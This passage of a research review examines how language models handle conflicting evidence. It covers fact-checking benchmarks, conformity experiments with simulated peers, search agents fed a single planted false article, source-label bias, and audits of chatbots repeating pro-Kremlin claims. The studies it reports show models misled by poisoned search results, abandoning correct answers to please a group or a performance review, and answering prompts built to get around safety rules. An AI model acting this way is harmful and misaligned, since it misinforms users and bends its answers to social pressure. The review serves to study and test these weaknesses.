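| Qwen3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 75% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 81% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 76% | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 218 | 72% | 0 |

All four models almost always failed to recognise conflicting evidence, although "conflicting" was one of the listed answers. The models Naphade tested did much better, but they only had to say which answer each document supported. Here the models had to decide without prompting that disagreement in the evidence made "conflicting" the right answer.

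The larger models scored lower mainly because they answered "not enough information" more often. One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names. Qwen3.5 9B labeled the evidence as supporting the claim, as the annotators had. The 27B model answered "not enough information" because the names were missing, which is defensible because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning turned off, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are worse at reading evidence.

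To measure the effect of order, they asked the 9B model for its verdict on each claim five times with the passages shuffled. All five verdicts matched on only 200 of the 300 claims. Taking the majority verdict raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196, but the number of recognised conflicts fell from seven to six.

The researchers also tested a procedure in which some models quote evidence for or against a claim and another model audits the quotations. None of its six versions recognised any of the conflicting claims. The procedure could label a claim as conflicting only if the auditor accepted evidence on both sides, which it rarely did. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these. Agreement between two such models is therefore much weaker evidence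 than agreement between two independent judges.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only items about other claims. The 9B model still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, probably because the models had learned the answers in training or because some of the items happened to be relevant. A verdict is therefore not a reliable sign that a model found the answer in the documents.

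### What a good answer looks like

When documents disagree, a model can choose a side, report both or decline to answer. Recent test sets try to specify when each response is appropriate. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels its conflict cases by whether a responsible response should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs models not to abstain merely because documents disagree if they can still give an answer that accounts for the conflict.

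The right choice depends on why the documents disagree:

- On whether vaccines cause autism, one of Naphade's examples, a search can find pages for both answers, but the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. Giving both sides equal space would mislead the reader.
- Two figures for the population of a town may come from different years. A good answer gives the newer one with its date.
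- On whether infinite scrolling is good web design, informed people disagree, and a good answer explains why.
- If none of the documents bears on the question, the model should say that it lacks evidence. This is different from saying that the evidence is divided.

A yes-or-no format hides these differences. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that health answers can mislead patients even when every statement accurately reflects a source document.

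### Scoring how answers treat disagreement

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tried to measure whether longer answers acknowledge conflicts. Their method, ConflictScore, has a language model split an answer into separate claims and check each claim against every document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a position on a claim. A claim with three documents for it and one against contributes 0.25 to this average. Lower is meant to be better for both scores.

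On 2,293 test cases, the method with Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 98% of the other cases. The researchers reviewed 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

They then had three models write reports from 100 sets of conflicting passages in ConflictingQA. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims in the reports were in conflict. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered that share by only one or two percentage points. More detailed rules did no better overall, and for Qwen3 32B they raised the share from 54% to 56%.

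These scores may underrate some balanced reports. The sentence "Some studies link aspartame to cancer, but others find no link" counts as free of conflict because it is a single qualified claim that documents on both sides can support. If a report instead describes a study that found a link and then one that did not, the method may split this into two claims and count both as conflicting, even though this description is more informative. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules, which asked models to attribute information to its sources, did not help.

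A report can also lower the first score by leaving out the dispute or adding undisputed facts. A claim that every document contradicts doesn't count as a conflict, although the second score penalises it. Both scores treat all documents as equally reliable, so on whether vaccines cause autism, they would reward hedging that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Using conflicts as feedback

Liu and colleagues also used the method to help models revise their answers. They took two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and supplied ten documents from Google for each. Each model answered a question, used the method to check its own answer for conflicts with the documents, and then answered again given the result. The last two columns of the table cover only questions on which the method found a conflict.

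| Model | Accuracy, first answer | With a prompt to weigh the evidence | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

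The models changed wrong answers far more often than right ones, so the feedback did not just make them switch at random. But the gain over the prompt to weigh the evidence was only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. The feedback condition also gave the model a second attempt, which the other two did not. No test had the model answer again without information about conflicts, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempt.

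One of the lost answers concerned chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum is illegal but chewing it is not. The model answered correctly at first, but after the feedback it switched because several seemingly authoritative documents stated that chewing gum was illegal too. When gpt-oss 20B was made to assess the documents' trustworthiness before revising its answers, its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

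## Answers from other participants as evidence

Web pages usually give reasons for the answers they support, but in tests with simulated peers, a model typically receives only a list of the other participants' answers. It therefore has to weigh their agreement without any supporting arguments.

### Asch's experiment and its adaptation

The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who published his first results in 1951. A participant sat with seven to nine other people and had to say aloud which of three lines matched a target line. The others were working for Asch and answered first. On certain trials they all named the same obviously wrong line, and the real participants gave that answer about 32% of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer instead, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

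To adapt this for a language model, experimenters usually first check that the model can answer a question alone. They then ask it again with lines such as "Participant 1: C" in the prompt, which they write themselves instead of collecting answers from other models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) argue that this simplification loses little, since models in a real multi-agent system also receive each other's answers as text.

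Four years after Asch's paper, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Informational influence occurs when a person treats the others' answers as evidence about what is true. Normative influence occurs when a person agrees in order to be accepted or to avoid conflict. A model in an experiment has no reputation to protect, so researchers use "normative" for behaviour that depends on the social consequences of an answer instead of the evidence for it.

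### When agreement should change an answer

Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and seven participants say "no". If each participant is right 70% of the time and they answered independently, their answers multiply the odds on "no" by (0.7 / 0.3)⁷, or about 377. The model started at 19 to 1 for "yes", so it should switch to "no" with about 95% confidence. Switching is the best response to the available evidence even if "yes" is correct. If the seven are copies of one participant, their answers multiply the odds by only 2.33, and the model should stay with "yes" at 89%.

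Answers from agents that run on the same model are much less independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. By the formula for correlated reports, seven such answers are equivalent to between 1.03 and 1.7 independent ones, so the model in the example should keep its answer. Bara shows that giving the agents different prompts cannot remove the errors they share.

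Different models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models, which makes their three votes worth about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones. One reason is that the models often had the same poor evidence, and another is that some questions are hard for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which used the card game Hanabi, differences in difficulty were enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research that found higher error correlations among more capable models.

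### The same answer without a speaker

A list of participants' answers could influence a model through the presence of speakers or through the repetition of an answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, they added six lines and asked again, with its first answer still visible. In the main test, all six lines asserted the wrong option that the model had originally considered most likely.

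The control without speakers repeated "The answer is B." six times after the words "The following text appeared before your final answer". Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, to named people in conversation, or to a panel of expert professors. Two other controls asserted no answer. The table also includes a reverse test in which every line asserted the right answer.

| Text added before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong, wrong lines | Wrong answers that became right, right lines |
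|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

(The first two rows add no assertions, so "wrong lines" and "right lines" don't apply to them.)

Most of the apparent effect of social pressure remained when the answers were not attributed to any speakers. Attributing them to an expert panel raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points. This increase came mostly from the sentence introducing the panel, as the word "Expert" before each line had little effect by itself. Attributing the answers to numbered people lowered the rate by 9.1 points on average, although it raised the rate in two of the six models.

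Several checks suggest that the models responded to the content of the assertion. Rewording each line left the rate at 65.9%, but asserting an option that did not exist reduced it to 15.2%. In a separate test on two of the models, adding a prefix that described the lines as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97% to 52%. The models rarely mentioned the inserted text. When Hu and Qu asked the models why they had changed their answers, 95% of the explanations gave reasons from the subject matter.

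Hu and Qu's test of repetition casts doubt on their suggestion that models may treat repeated assertions as independent evidence. In the same two models, one unattributed line changed 91.6% of right answers, while six identical lines changed 74.7%. With named speakers, one changed 51.3% and six changed 62.7%. The single line "The answer is B." may have had the largest effect because it looks like an answer key, while adding a person's name makes it look like an opinion. If so, the version without speakers is a different kind of source, and subtracting its rate from the rate with speakers doesn't isolate a social effect.

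Some of the changes also had little to do with following the text. When all six unattributed lines asserted the correct answer, 25.7% of initially correct answers still became wrong. With the options hidden, 75.4% became wrong under wrong assertions, but a request to double-check was enough to change about 49%. The control is still valuable, because without it a researcher would have attributed changes to the speakers that also occur without them.

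### Frontier models and words that fit

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) replaced the lines in Asch's experiment with sentences with a missing word. They tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon on ten sentences. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times. It then chose among four words 100 times alone, and 100 times after seeing one, two, five or ten participants choose a word it had favoured less.

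In one sentence, GPT-6 Sol had to choose the word for what a student feels on seeing trigonometry problems on an exam. Without other participants' answers, it never picked "anxiety" over "dread". It picked "anxiety" in 22 of 100 trials when shown that one participant had picked it, in 96 when five had, and in 68 when ten had. It never picked "excitement", however many participants had.

The averages follow the same pattern. With ten participants, the models' choice of the group's word rose by 49 percentage points when it was a word they had regularly used themselves, 30 points when it was an unused word with nearly the same meaning, 24 when its meaning was partly similar, and zero when its meaning was very different. For words the models had regularly used, the increase ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference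 on average.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label shifts towards a model's own words informational and shifts towards unused words normative. But a single process could produce both. Evidence that multiplies the odds on a word by ten raises its probability from 30% to 81%, or from 1% to 9%, so a less plausible word would shift much less even if the model treated both the same way. Several of the words also fit each sentence, so switching from "dread" to "anxiety" is hardly a mistake. The experiment shows that current frontier models readily switch between acceptable answers to follow others, but it doesn't test whether they would give up a factual answer. It also lacks a control without speakers.

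### Testing for normative influence

An experimenter can test normative influence directly by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the social consequences. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other participants preferred the alternative. In one version they told the model that the ballot was secret, and in another that everyone would see each person's vote.

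With four opposing participants, four of the six models voted with them more often when the ballot was public. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly conformed in any version, and GPT-5.1, on which a public ballot had almost no effect. GPT-5.1 did conform much more when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B also conformed more when the others had seen the room, which is a form of informational influence.

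The other participants know no more about fruit when the ballot is public, so evidence cannot explain the difference between the two versions. The design is therefore better suited to detecting normative influence than a test with a right answer. However, a model may be predicting how a person in such a meeting would vote. The 120 runs per condition also give less precise rates than 120 independent answers would, because most of the models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time.

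Bito and colleagues also gave one participant a history of winning support in earlier meetings. Four models then followed that participant more often. In three of them, some of this influence carried over to a stranger wearing the same colour of shirt, though one model showed the opposite effect.

Experiments can also look for signs that a model has changed only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" Three participants gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5 4B changed 8% of its correct answers to the group's answer, Gemma 4 E4B changed 25%, Qwen3.6 27B changed 39% and Llama 3.1 8B changed 90%.

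Ni and Zou then used a method that translates a model's internal state into words. In the first three models, the original intermediate fact (Spain, in this example) was still detectable after the model had conformed, though only barely in Llama. This is weak evidence of private disagreement, because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a model could represent Spain without still favouring Madrid. Artificially strengthening the signal restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models.

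Qwen3.5 4B gave in to the group 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with a single adviser. Part of what looks like resistance to a group may therefore be a tendency to keep an answer that is still in the context.

### Group labels

Soffer and colleagues tested whether it matters who the other participants are. They showed 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the answers of seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and they did not show the model its earlier answer. When nobody had a group label, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases.

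The labels divided participants into a Blue and a Green group, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in 16.7% of cases when the majority belonged to their own group and in 7.6% when it belonged to the other. The difference was largest for the colours, at 16.4% when the majority was Blue, the model's own group, and 4.2% when it was Green. Colour is unrelated to accuracy, so this difference cannot reflect sensible weighing of evidence. Ignoring the Green group improved the models' answers here because every majority was wrong, but it would make them worse if that group were right.

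Claims of trustworthiness had larger effects, although safety training is at best a weak sign of skill at logic puzzles. The rate was 19.6% when the prompt described the majority as having passed safety training or an audit, and 6.2% when the majority lacked this credential.

Soffer and colleagues report much lower overall conformity rates than Hu and Qu, even for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B conformed to seven unlabelled participants at most 16.9% of the time, but in Hu and Qu's test it changed 78% of its right answers to wrong ones after six numbered people disagreed. Hu and Qu counted any change to a wrong answer, and their second request may have suggested that the first answer was mistaken. Conformity rates therefore depend on the test format as well as the model, so comparing them across studies is weak evidence of which models are more easily influenced.

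### Human experts and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared human experts with other language models. They asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, and told them that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when told that nine others had given it.

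| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as language models. These figures include questions that the tested models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the tested models erred 10% to 12% of the time without advice, so advice from nine language models raised their error rate by only about five percentage points.

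In a second test, one human and one language model disagreed. The models being tested changed their original answers in only 4% to 13% of cases. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes were towards the human's answer, but when the human was a friend, 28% to 40% were. This fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that ordinary human participants had no more influence than AI assistants.

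Bajaj and Tiganj made the advice right half the time, so it contained no information. But a model that sees only one question can't detect this, and it is reasonable to assume that experts know more. The size of the effect is more informative. In Llama 3.3 70B, nine opposing experts multiplied the odds on their answer by about 2,900, which would be correct for nine independent experts who are each right 71% of the time. Nine language models multiplied the odds by about 40. If all nine were copies of one model, that would be correct only if that model were right 98% of the time.

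The preference for experts may not hold when models have better information. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models rated human experts as more trustworthy, but when they saw examples of past performance, they bet on an algorithm more often than on the expert. Even on the heart disease task, where they favored the algorithm least, they chose it 53% of the time and the human 35%.

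### One correct ally

Soffer and colleagues also replaced some of the seven wrong answers with correct ones. The table shows how often models still gave the majority's original wrong answer in the condition without group labels or reasoning.

| Wrong and correct participants | Models of 3–4B | Models of 7–14B | Models of 27–72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6 and 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
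| 5 and 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 and 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One ally eliminated most of the conformity among Asch's participants but had little effect on the models. Soffer and colleagues describe the smaller models as following a majority-count rule, which they contrast with updating on evidence. But when participants are equally reliable and independent, the two are hard to tell apart. With one ally, the wrong answer still leads by five votes, and the correct answer gains a majority only with the fourth ally. The sharp drop in conformity in Asch's experiment is harder to explain as a use of evidence. Neither account explains why conformity rose slightly in the smaller models with one ally.

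The models made more errors when one participant from the other group gave the right answer than when every participant was wrong. They answered wrongly in 16.7% of cases when all seven participants were wrong, and in 21.4% when six from the model's own group were wrong and one from the other group was right. A correct answer from the other group should not count as evidence for a wrong one unless the model has reason to think that group is usually wrong.

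### Reasoning before answering

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut the rate for an unlabelled unanimous majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also narrowed the gap between the two groups, with rates of 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other, and largely removed the harmful effect of an ally from the other group.

Resisting the majority leads to errors when the majority is right. When four participants were correct and three were wrong, the smallest models gave the wrong answer in 9.9% of cases with reasoning and 3.5% without it. Soffer and colleagues report that *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) also found that reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct consensus. In a test with only wrong majorities, this resistance would count as an improvement.

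### What the prompts reveal about the participants

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models how accurate the other participants were. In their medical scenario, a symptom indicates the right disease 66.7% of the time, and one to three other clinicians are each right equally often. If the clinicians judge independently, the probability that a diagnosis is right can be calculated for each combination of symptom and clinicians' opinions. Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned step by step and then gave a diagnosis and a confidence level. Their average confidence was 77% when the correct probability was 80%, and 86% when it was 89%.

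In a legal scenario where every signal was right only 55% of the time, the models gave their own evidence 0.81 times the correct weight and the advisers' answers just over 1.55 times. If one adviser contradicts the model's evidence, these weights would give the adviser's answer a probability of 54% instead of the correct 50%. A forced choice would hide how small this error is, because a model with these weights would choose the adviser's answer every time. Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight to uncertainty, but each level of accuracy appeared with a different subject, so the legal setting could also be responsible.

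In most of the other experiments, the prompt gives at most a label for the participants, such as "expert" or "friend", and no record of how often they have been right. A model that abandons an answer in these tests may be overestimating the participants' accuracy, but nothing in the prompt would correct the estimate. A model that can solve a problem alone also has its own evidence against the group, though that evidence can be weak. In the cases where Soffer and colleagues' models conformed more often than Asch's participants, the models' median accuracy when answering alone was 48.5%. On a four-option test, a model that reached this score by knowing some answers and guessing the rest would have guessed about a third of its correct answers.

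The experiments provide even less information about whether participants are independent. The closest thing to it is the model family labels, since seven participants from one family probably share many errors. This is as true of seven GPT models as of seven from the model's own family, yet the models followed their own family in 16.4% of cases and GPT models in 6.9%. None of these experiments compares seven participants described as independent with the same seven described as copies of one model, although in the example with 95% confidence, whether the model should change its answer depends only on that description.

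## Search agents and public chatbots

In the experiments so far, the researcher chose which reports the model would see. A search agent, a model that can query a search engine and open the results, makes that choice itself. If two pages disagree, it can look for a third. But it also decides when to stop searching, and it usually starts with the top results. A false page can therefore mislead it by outweighing the true pages it has read, or by leading it to stop searching before it reads any true ones.

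### An artificial web with one false article

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 generated the topics, laws, organisations and events, along with the news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites that cover them. Every site has a credibility score, between 0.1 and 0.4 for 43% of the sites and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the rest. The agent never sees these scores, so it has to judge a site by its name, its writing and whether other sites agree with it. Counting a site's articles doesn't help, because the experimenters set publishing frequency independently of credibility.

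The test has 587 questions with exact answers. To remove questions that a model could answer without searching, the experimenters asked GPT-5 every question four times without tools and dropped those it answered correctly at least twice.

One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and cites a study that doesn't exist. It also attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft of the law, which gives the reader a reason to dismiss every article that contradicts it.

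In the control condition, each search returns the ten most relevant results. In the other condition, the experimenters insert one false article at the top of the first search's results and leave the rest of the web unchanged. The agent can search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the prompt, the experimenters warn it that some sources are unreliable and advise it to compare several. Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times in each condition.

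| Model | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, false article first | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The last two models failed almost every question even without the false article, so only the first four show its effect.

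The agents hardly searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question in the control condition and 6.61 with the false article. The models also remained confident as their accuracy fell. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. More searching might have helped it, but GPT-5 sometimes gave the same wrong answer after reading five or six articles, including true ones that gave it the evidence it needed.

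People who used the same tools on 50 of the questions were right 98% of the time in the control condition and 93% of the time with the false article, so the questions are answerable. The comparison with the models is less exact because each question appeared in both conditions, and someone who saw the control version first may have remembered the answer.

### Does the top position matter?

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't test this, because the false article is either in first place or absent. Testing it would require putting the same article in fifth or tenth place.

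*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) provides some evidence against it. The study tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. A single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. The document's apparent authority and style affected this share. Its rank in the search results had little effect, as did adding more misleading documents. Rank may still matter for an agent that opens only one result, as GPT-4o did on the penalty question.

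When models checked these documents as a separate task, they consistently classified them as misleading. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap with logic problems, where models used proposed solutions that they rejected when asked to check them.

### Newer models and early stopping

The newest model in Shah and Ozgur's study is GPT-5 (2025). *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar experiment with more recent models. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates with delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The second condition adds one ordinary-looking document, here a short trade-publication review, that names the wrong supplier. Its position in the results depends on the search engine.

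| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The newer models were therefore still easy to mislead. The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.4 lost 66 percentage points in the agent program that all five models shared, but 48 in another. Neither this study nor Shah and Ozgur's includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave copied reports the correct weight in Shao and colleagues' test.

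Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the records. *DRNOISE* illustrates the effect with a simple model. Suppose an agent needs five more searches to find the records that refute the false document, and before each one there is a 20% chance that it stops and accepts the document's answer. It completes all five searches with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it gives the false answer about 67% of the time. This holds even if it recognises every refutation it finds and solves every task when the false document is absent. Allowing it more searches wouldn't help, because it stops before reaching the limit. Some agents gave the false answer even after retrieving the decisive records, so early stopping isn't the whole explanation.

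In the main comparisons of both studies, the added document is always false, so an agent that distrusted every convenient answer would score well even if it rejected correct summaries elsewhere. The tests with only wrong majorities have the same limitation.

### Which sources agents choose

Agents also have to choose among results that don't contradict each other, such as similar products from different shops. The experiments with fictional outlets showed that models prefer some types of source. When the sources are real, a model can also use what it learned about each one in training.

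*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on items with equivalent content, varying the outlet, journal or shop named as the source. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health but 19% of the time on computer vision. Others depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its X handle.

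In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents search the real web for products, accommodation and academic papers, using 4,822 requests. Agents may choose one site more often just because it has better items, so the researchers compared items from different sites that a model had judged, without seeing the site names, to meet the same requirements. They also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

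All 12 agents preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent selected just one of the two. The agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. They did so 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better item from the preferred one.

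The 68% figure probably overstates the effect of the site's name. The researchers identified the preferred sites from the same runs, so a site could count as preferred because its items had advantages that the listed requirements didn't cover. A second experiment avoids this problem by swapping the site labels of two items while keeping their text fixed. Depending on the agent, a preferred site's label raised the selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation. Three of the twelve accommodation results were not statistically significant.

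A site's name can be evidence when other information is missing. Some agents justified a choice by saying the shop usually had low prices, although the page gave no price. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the share of choices for the preferred site fell from 88% to 59% in Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, but only from 96% to 94% in Qwen3.5 27B. Missing prices therefore explain much of the preference in Tulu but little of it in Qwen.

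### Political leaning of cited news sources

News outlets raise the same question in a more contentious form. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covers one event, with one article from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by the website AllSides. The models answered a question about the event using both articles and cited the ones they relied on. The score is

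(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones. Scores ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, and GPT-4o scored 9.2%. The highest score corresponds to a 55 to 45 split, or about 24% more citations for left-leaning outlets, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a 10.64% greater likelihood of citing the left.

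Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the imbalance but left a slight preference for the left-leaning articles. Swapping the names moved the score about twice as far as removing them, which almost reversed the original preference. So the models responded mainly to the names. Khan and colleagues found the same with 3,855 news events. For each event, models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the source labels, the models' choices followed the labels. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

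Dai and colleagues also found that GPT-4o identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from the text and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name. The correct labels came from ratings of the outlets, so when given the name, the model only needed to know those ratings.

Neither study measured how accurate the articles or the outlets were, so the models may have favoured some outlets for their politics, their reputation for accuracy, or both. Dai and colleagues warn that hiding names could make models more likely to cite unreliable sites.

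Citations in actual use lean the same way. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. About 9% were to news sources. These citations were concentrated on a few outlets and leaned liberal, but rarely went to low-credibility outlets. Citation counts alone can't show whether the model or the search engine caused the imbalance, because they don't include the pages the model could have cited but didn't.

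### Auditing public chatbots

In an audit, researchers put questions to a chatbot as an ordinary user would. This tests the whole product, including its search engine and safety filters, on real rather than simulated propaganda. But they usually don't know which pages the chatbot retrieved, how the search engine ranked them or which version of the model answered. If the chatbot repeats a false claim, they can't tell whether it ignored better evidence or never received any.

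NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has conducted the best-known audits. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports on a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers.

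NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

The type of question matters for interpreting these rates. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three types in NewsGuard's later August 2025 audit: neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious prompts designed to get around safety rules. A chatbot that repeats a false claim in response to a malicious prompt may still be able to identify the claim as false, so the failure isn't necessarily an error in weighing evidence. The audits also use only false claims, so a chatbot that denied every claim would score well.

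Changes over time are also hard to interpret. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the share of responses repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes NewsGuard. If all the remaining responses were debunks, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of responses repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) names web access as another cause of the change.

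### Deliberate flooding or a lack of better sources?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) disputes NewsGuard's interpretation and compares two explanations. One is "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false claims so that models absorb or retrieve them. The other is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds mostly poor ones.

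In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The researchers also counted the answers that cited a Pravda site, and found 34 (8%). Only four of these cited it to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

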